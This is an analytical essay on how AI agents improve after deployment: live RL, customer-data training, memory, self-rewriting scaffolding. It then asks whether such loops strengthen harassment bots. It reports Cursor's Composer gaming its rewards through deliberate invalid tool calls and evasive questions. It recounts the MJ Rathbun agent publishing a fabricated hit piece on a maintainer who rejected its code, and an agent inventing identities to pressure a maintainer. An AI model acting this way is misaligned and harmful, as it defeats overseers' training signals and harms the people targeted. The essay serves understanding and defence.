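Most deployed AI agents don't get better at their work by doing it. The model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, so the model retains nothing from the session. An agent can correct itself during a session because the model's input includes a record of what has happened so far, but the next session starts without that record unless some software has saved it.

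Agents can improve after release in three ways. The developer can train a new version of the model on records of use. The agent can save notes, instructions or code that it reads in later sessions. The operator, who runs the agent, can swap in a newer model. Suppose a shop's returns agent keeps refunding gifts to the wrong person. The developer could train on many such failures, the agent could save a note to ask whether an item was a gift, or the operator could switch to a model that already asks. Customers would notice the same improvement in each case. Yang and colleagues make a related distinction between improving a model's internal capabilities and building agents that adapt through tools, memory and feedback.

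### Turning users' reactions into rewards

When people accept, edit or reject an agent's work, a developer can convert their reactions into rewards. Cursor does this with Tab, the part of its code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

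0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)]

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model gives to a. The average has to cover the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor must release each new version and collect fresh reactions before the next update. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, with Tab handling over 400 million requests a day.

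The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The new model mainly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. That spares programmers interruptions, but it doesn't show that the model writes better code.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated training environments reproduce a programmer's computer much better than the programmer. Training on real use removes that mismatch. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and runs tests to catch anything that got worse. It can release a new version as often as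 every five hours.

Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report how many training cycles produced them or whether later cycles helped as much as earlier ones. Live training could compound if a better model attracted harder work, because the model would then learn from users' reactions to its work on harder problems.

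### What developers collect from customers

Other large developers also train on data from customers' use, though their policies don't describe a training cycle measured in hours. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on data from individuals' use of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

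In 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents this as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* stresses that users have to opt out and that Anthropic had previously stood out by not using such data. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if a user agrees. It excludes its commercial services from training.

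Since April 2026, GitHub has trained models on individuals' use of its coding assistant Copilot, including the outputs they accept or modify, unless they opt out. It does not train on use of the business versions. GitHub reports that earlier training on Microsoft employees' sessions raised the acceptance rates of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but gives no figures. None of the three companies discloses how much of a new model's improvement comes from customers' data.

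### Notes and skill libraries

An agent with a memory can carry information between sessions without any training. After a task, the model writes down what worked or failed, and the surrounding software stores the note. When a similar task arrives, the software adds the note to the prompt. A skill library stores longer procedures, sometimes with working code. For an agent that handles store returns, a skill might list the steps for refunding a gift and include a short program that finds the original buyer.

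*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) tested a memory system on 100 task instances. Without memory, the agent handled each instance separately. With memory, it worked through related instances in sequence and could reuse what it had saved. After the first attempt, an automatic verifier gave feedback, and the agent tried again in a fresh environment.

| Condition | Solved on first attempt | Solved after feedback |
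|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 48 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Memory on | 64 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Memory improved first attempts slightly more than the verifier's feedback improved the results of the agent without memory. It also cut the average attempt from 419 seconds to 348. But the instances were related, so the result shows that notes help with similar tasks and is only weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. It also doesn't show compounding, which would require notes from early tasks to help the agent write more useful notes later.

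A fair comparison needs an agent with no memory. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) gives each no-memory run a new session and working folder, and shares no history or cached files between runs. The memory software can also affect results before the agent has saved anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested this by adding the software with only a neutral starting memory, and found no measurable effect on four models. Any later gain over that starting memory must then come from what the system saved.

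*MIRIX-2.0* (2026) tested whether notes help with new tasks by freezing the agent's memory after a learning period and then giving the agent tasks it hadn't seen. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the quality of the saved procedures mattered more than having a memory.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

An agent can also save changes to its scaffolding, the code around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and order of work. In theory, such changes could compound, because a better programming agent might make better changes to itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system to test this. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system replaces the proof with a test:

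1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read records of the parent's work and propose an improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The weight that decides how often the system picks an agent as a parent is

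w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score between 0 and 1, and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. This lets it pursue changes that pay off only after further work.

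After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose between agents, but selection inflated that score. The language models stayed frozen throughout, but the system learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

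Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, even as later agents improved. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, so about 11 of the 30 points gained seem to have depended on improved agents doing the rewriting. This comparison is close to the test for compounding that changes only the generator. However, the full system cost more than twice as much to run, and it was run only once on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the difference was 10 points, and three runs of the full system varied by only about 2 points.

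The archive mattered even more. When the system kept only the latest working agent, it reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, because one bad change made every later change harder.

People had set the method for choosing parents in advance, so the system couldn't improve it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

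### Swapping in a newer model

Zhang and colleagues also ran other models in both the original and the rewritten scaffolding, so readers can compare the benefit of self-rewriting with the benefit of switching models.

| Test and model | Original scaffolding | Rewritten scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during rewriting) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
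| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used for testing during rewriting) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score to 32.0%, a higher score than 80 rounds of rewriting had produced. The rewritten scaffolding added little to either Claude model on this benchmark, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the improvements carry over between models. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original scaffolding, but 9.5 points better with the rewritten scaffolding. How much an operator gains from a new model can therefore depend on the scaffolding.

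Cursor's customers gained more from a new model version than from the reported live training, although the two gains were measured differently. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, according to Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins*. Like Composer 2.5, Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, so much of its ability came from outside Cursor.

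Through this route, an agent's gains can compound only if records of its work help train the next model. But saved skills can still work after the model is upgraded. In *MemSkill* (2026), the system learned skills for managing memory with a Llama model, and those skills also worked with a Qwen model on simulated household tasks. The Qwen agent succeeded 81.3% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more than with the best competing memory method.

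### How errors build up

A false note can mislead an agent long after the event that produced it. Suppose the returns agent's refund fails during a brief outage and it saves the note "This card type can't receive refunds." In later sessions it offers store credit instead, so it never retries the refund that would prove the note wrong. If 5% of notes are false and the errors are independent, a library of 50 notes has about a 92% chance of containing at least one false note. Replacing the model doesn't remove false notes, so someone has to check them against new results or delete them.

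Live training can put a mistake into a model's parameters and spread it to every user. Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit two faults in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than with a simulated benchmark.

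That argument depends on users noticing the problem. A programmer may accept code with a hidden security flaw, or be satisfied by a confident but wrong explanation. If the reward counts only acceptance and satisfaction, training can favour work that pleases people over work that is correct. Tracking whether an edit stays in the code gives a better signal, since later tests may expose a fault, but an edit still earns the full reward if nobody finds its flaw.

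The people who provide feedback may also differ from the people the agent serves. Suppose experienced programmers accept short, unexplained edits 70% of the time and explained edits 50% of the time, while beginners accept them 30% and 60% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, explained edits are accepted more often, at 55% against 50%. But if experienced programmers provide 80% of the feedback, unexplained edits are accepted more often, at 62% against 52%. Training on that feedback would make the agent worse for beginners, and if some of them left, the next round of feedback would be even less balanced. Policies that exclude business customers or let people opt out can create such an imbalance, as can early training on one company's employees.

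### Checking a claim that an agent learns

Suppose a company advertises a support agent that "learns from every conversation" and reports that it resolved 60% of requests in January and 75% in June. A reader can check the claim by asking what changed, who changed it, what signal guided the change, and what baseline the company used.

For example, a company might have switched to a newer model in March, and its agent might have saved 400 notes. The company might count it as a success when a customer doesn't write back within a day, though the customer could also have given up. It might compare its results with January's, which came from different customers who may have had harder problems.

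For a fairer comparison, testers could give three versions of the agent the same 200 requests and check whether each problem was really solved. If the January model without notes solved 61%, the June model without notes 72% and the June model with notes 74%, the new model would account for 11 points of the 13-point gain. The notes would account for the other 2 points, or four requests out of 200, which could easily be chance.

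## Do these loops make automated harassment bots more capable?

A harassment bot is an automated account or agent whose output attacks, intimidates or pressures a particular person. Synthetic data probably makes such bots more capable, but mostly indirectly. Developers use synthetic data to improve general-purpose models, and anyone who runs a bot on a newer model benefits without training anything. There is no known public case of a harassment bot improving by training on its own output.

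Automated harassment involves several abilities, and better training doesn't improve them all equally. Writing fluent abuse takes little skill, so the main limit is whether the model refuses. Researching a target takes more skill, because the bot has to find a person's history and work out what might hurt them. The other abilities are persistence, which means keeping up the pressure over many exchanges and responding to what the target does; coordination, which means making several accounts pass for independent people; and evading moderation. Research and persistence depend on the same skills as ordinary agent work, such as searching, using tools and finishing long tasks, and developers now teach those skills partly in synthetic environments.

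### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison 2026, *12th February 2026*). Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing the proposal was routine, because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code.

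The agent then wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. It searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, used personal information it had found online, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including that research can be a weapon and that it should fight back. It later apologised but left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

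*The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, published by The Decoder, reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, check for mentions of itself, respond to comments and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After people reacted badly, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

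A plain text file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

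Much of this depends on claims by someone who stayed anonymous. The only independent record is the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and it doesn't show which model wrote the post or what the operator told the agent in private. It shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running by itself. He later estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent.

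None of these accounts mentions any training on the agent's own output. The operator switched between models from several companies, and a change to one model's parameters wouldn't have carried over to another, but text did. According to SOUL.md, the agent started each session fresh, its files were its memory, and it should update them. The operator couldn't say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed, so the agent may have written them itself. It may also have picked up ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time. If the agent did write those lines, its own output made it more combative through its memory, but not more skilled.

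The attack also failed, because Shambaugh didn't accept the code. In his first post he called the attack ineffectual, but after the operator came forward he described personalised harassment as cheap to produce, hard to trace and effective. The incident is better evidence that such harassment is cheap and hard to trace than that it is effective. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he knew an agent had written the attack, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and could spend hours that day drafting his own account. Someone less prepared might have given in.

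The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that invented online identities during a cyber test and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Skill that comes with the underlying model

MJ Rathbun researched and published its attack with the same abilities it used to contribute code. Training that makes agents better at software work can therefore also make them better at such attacks, even if the training data contains no abuse.

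It is hard to say how much newer models add to harassment, because few researchers would measure it on real targets. Persuasion is the nearest skill with good measurements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI.

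The AI models still shifted opinion by 6.0 points more than the debaters. Most of the debaters then returned for two coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier chats. Afterwards the gap was 4.1 points, though the debaters' improvement was small enough to be chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

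The researchers prompted these general-purpose models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, but did not train them to persuade. Some of the models' persuasive skill may have come from synthetic data, but the study can't show how much. More capable models also aren't always more persuasive. In earlier experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which outsiders believe is considerably larger.

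Developers train their models to refuse harassment requests, so when an operator upgrades a bot's model, the new one may be more capable but also more likely to refuse. This protection is weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it not to refuse.

### Training on abuse

The most direct way to make harassment bots more capable with synthetic data is to fine-tune them on abusive examples. Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* that training on synthetic abusive conversations raised harmful output and made refusals rare.

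A model trained to refuse less may write insults it could always have written, without getting any better at researching a person or sustaining a campaign. In terms of the debate about reinforcement learning, this looks more like bringing out an ability than creating one. The change can still matter a great deal to the person being harassed. But the effect is limited, because once a model complies nearly every time, more training of this kind has few refusals left to remove.

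Persuasion research gives another reason to doubt that copying examples adds much skill. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned two open Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The models became only 0.3 points more persuasive, which could be chance. Their claims did become more accurate, so they had learned something from the examples.

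### Learning from people's reactions

The same researchers had more success with a reward model trained on people's reactions. They used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to train it to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive, which the researchers tested on 76,977 people in total.

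| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | +3.5 |
| Reward model picks replies, open Llama models | +2.3 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute (predicted) | +1.6 |
| Reward model picks replies, developers' own chat models | +0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |
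| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | +0.3 (may be chance) |

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 6 points on its own and about 9 when the reward model chose among its drafts, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small open model can therefore persuade about as well as a much larger commercial one without being subject to the larger model's safeguards. But the Llama model's own parameters did not change. The researchers also trained the reward model only once and did not retrain it on the improved system's conversations, so the result shows a single gain and does not test whether gains compound. Using the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

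The method worked because every participant reported an opinion before and after the chat, but a harasser has no such measure of the effect on a target. A target who stops replying may be frightened, bored or asleep, and an angry reply doesn't show whether the abuse hurt. A bot trained on replies could learn to provoke arguments without making anyone give in, much as Cursor's coding agent learned to ask questions when it should have written code.

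Targeting one person also produces very little data. Suppose one wording of a message gets a response 10% of the time and another 12%. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 3,800 messages of each kind. A campaign aimed at the general public could send that many quickly, but one aimed at a single person almost certainly couldn't. The bot could still adjust to what the target has just written, but that needs no training.

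A persuader needs people to keep listening and change their minds, whereas a harasser may only need to frighten them or wear them out. The participants in these experiments had volunteered, were paid and could leave. Personal information added less than half a point to persuasion, but it probably matters differently in harassment, because a stranger who mentions someone's home address can frighten them without making any argument.

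The persuasion results apply most directly to smears, where a third party has to believe what the bot wrote. Shambaugh worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the attack on him and report it as fact. In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much it had. A bot that invents details may therefore be as convincing to readers as one that checks them.

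### Swarms that learn from one another

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of a more capable kind of bot network in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Older networks mostly repeated the same message from many accounts. In a swarm, one operator could run thousands of AI personas that hold real conversations, share what works and change tactics together. The paper lists mass harassment among the dangers and describes campaigns against politicians, journalists and whistleblowers that look like spontaneous public anger. A target might withdraw from public life before anyone discovered that the anger was artificial.

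The researchers expect people to steer such swarms at first, with the agents making only limited adjustments. Later, they think, swarms could collect their own reward signals, such as engagement with each post, and test many versions of a message at once. They acknowledge that even these swarms couldn't improve without measurable feedback. A swarm meant to shift public opinion might get some from likes and shares, but one meant to silence a particular journalist has as little data to learn from as a single bot.

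The claim that these loops will make harassment bots more capable is a forecast, and there is little evidence that such bots improve themselves. The paper cites AI-generated fake videos in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, as well as fabricated news outlets, none of which had to learn from its own results. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network where ten agents promoted an invented candidate to 40 others that played ordinary users. The experiment compared agents that knew only the goal with agents that also knew their teammates or held strategy sessions. It tested whether agents can coordinate, not whether they get better at it from one campaign to the next, and it involved no real people.

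Agents can also help one another without anyone planning it. In the test that AISI reported, one agent left public instructions and accounts on GitHub, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. The agents' parameters never changed, so this resembles using saved notes more than training, and it would stop working if someone deleted the accounts.

A slower route does involve training. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with invented discussion, which developers might then collect as training text for new models. That would be a true data loop, but poorly suited to building a more capable harassment bot. The text might teach a new model false claims about a person, though filters that remove low-quality pages would catch some of it. The rest would reach everyone's models, including those that defenders use, and the swarm's operator would have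 no control over what they learned from it.

The lack of known self-improving swarms is weak evidence that none exist, because detection is poor. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) reports that Botometer, a program for spotting automated accounts, couldn't tell AI agents from people on a real platform, and that models built to detect AI-written text failed too. Harassment is harder to hide than covert persuasion because the target knows it is happening. But a target who receives a hundred hostile messages can't easily tell whether people or bots wrote them, let alone whether the bots had trained on earlier victims' reactions.

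### Synthetic data for defenders

Defenders can also use model-written material. They have few real examples of a new kind of attack until people have been harmed by it. Schroeder and colleagues propose filling an artificial social network with AI agents, releasing hostile swarms into it, and using the records to adjust the detectors used on real platforms. They suggest repeating this with new attacks designed to evade the improved detectors.

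This proposal is untested, and it has the usual weakness of synthetic environments. A detector could learn patterns specific to the model that plays the attackers and miss bots built on a different one. But defenders know which accounts in the simulation are bots, so the labels are always right, whereas even experts may disagree about accounts on a real platform.

Sincere anger is harder for detectors to handle because bot swarms are designed to imitate it. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts are harassment bots, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 bots and 999 people, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are bots. Raising the detection rate to 99% increases that share to just 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead increases it to 47%. Training a detector on simulated people who are angry for good reasons might therefore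 improve it more than training it on additional simulated bots. Schroeder and colleagues also expect people to discredit real critics by calling them bots, and false alarms would lend support to those accusations.

### Better bots or more of them?

A bot can do more damage without becoming more skilled if it is cheaper to run or if its operator runs more copies. The 2026 persuasion study separates skill from volume unusually well. The AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could say, and less from arguing better at the same length.

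Volume also lets an operator repeat an attack. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers suggest its influence outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to it. A bot can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing, whereas a human harasser gets tired. MJ Rathbun's 59-hour run required only occasional replies of five to ten words from its operator.

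If one hostile message in 1,000 leads its recipient to stop posting in public, someone who writes 20 a day would have this effect about once every 50 days. A thousand accounts that each send 20 equally crude messages a day would have it 20 times a day. Training that made each message a fifth more effective would raise that to 24. In this example, adding accounts matters far more than making each message more effective, and it requires no synthetic data, only a model that is cheap to run.

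More messages don't always have more effect. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from a Russian influence operation in 2016, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Harassers have an easier task because they need to reach only one person, who usually sees what strangers send. Limiting how many messages strangers can send to one account would weaken even a skilled large swarm of bots, but it wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun, which needed only one post on its own website.
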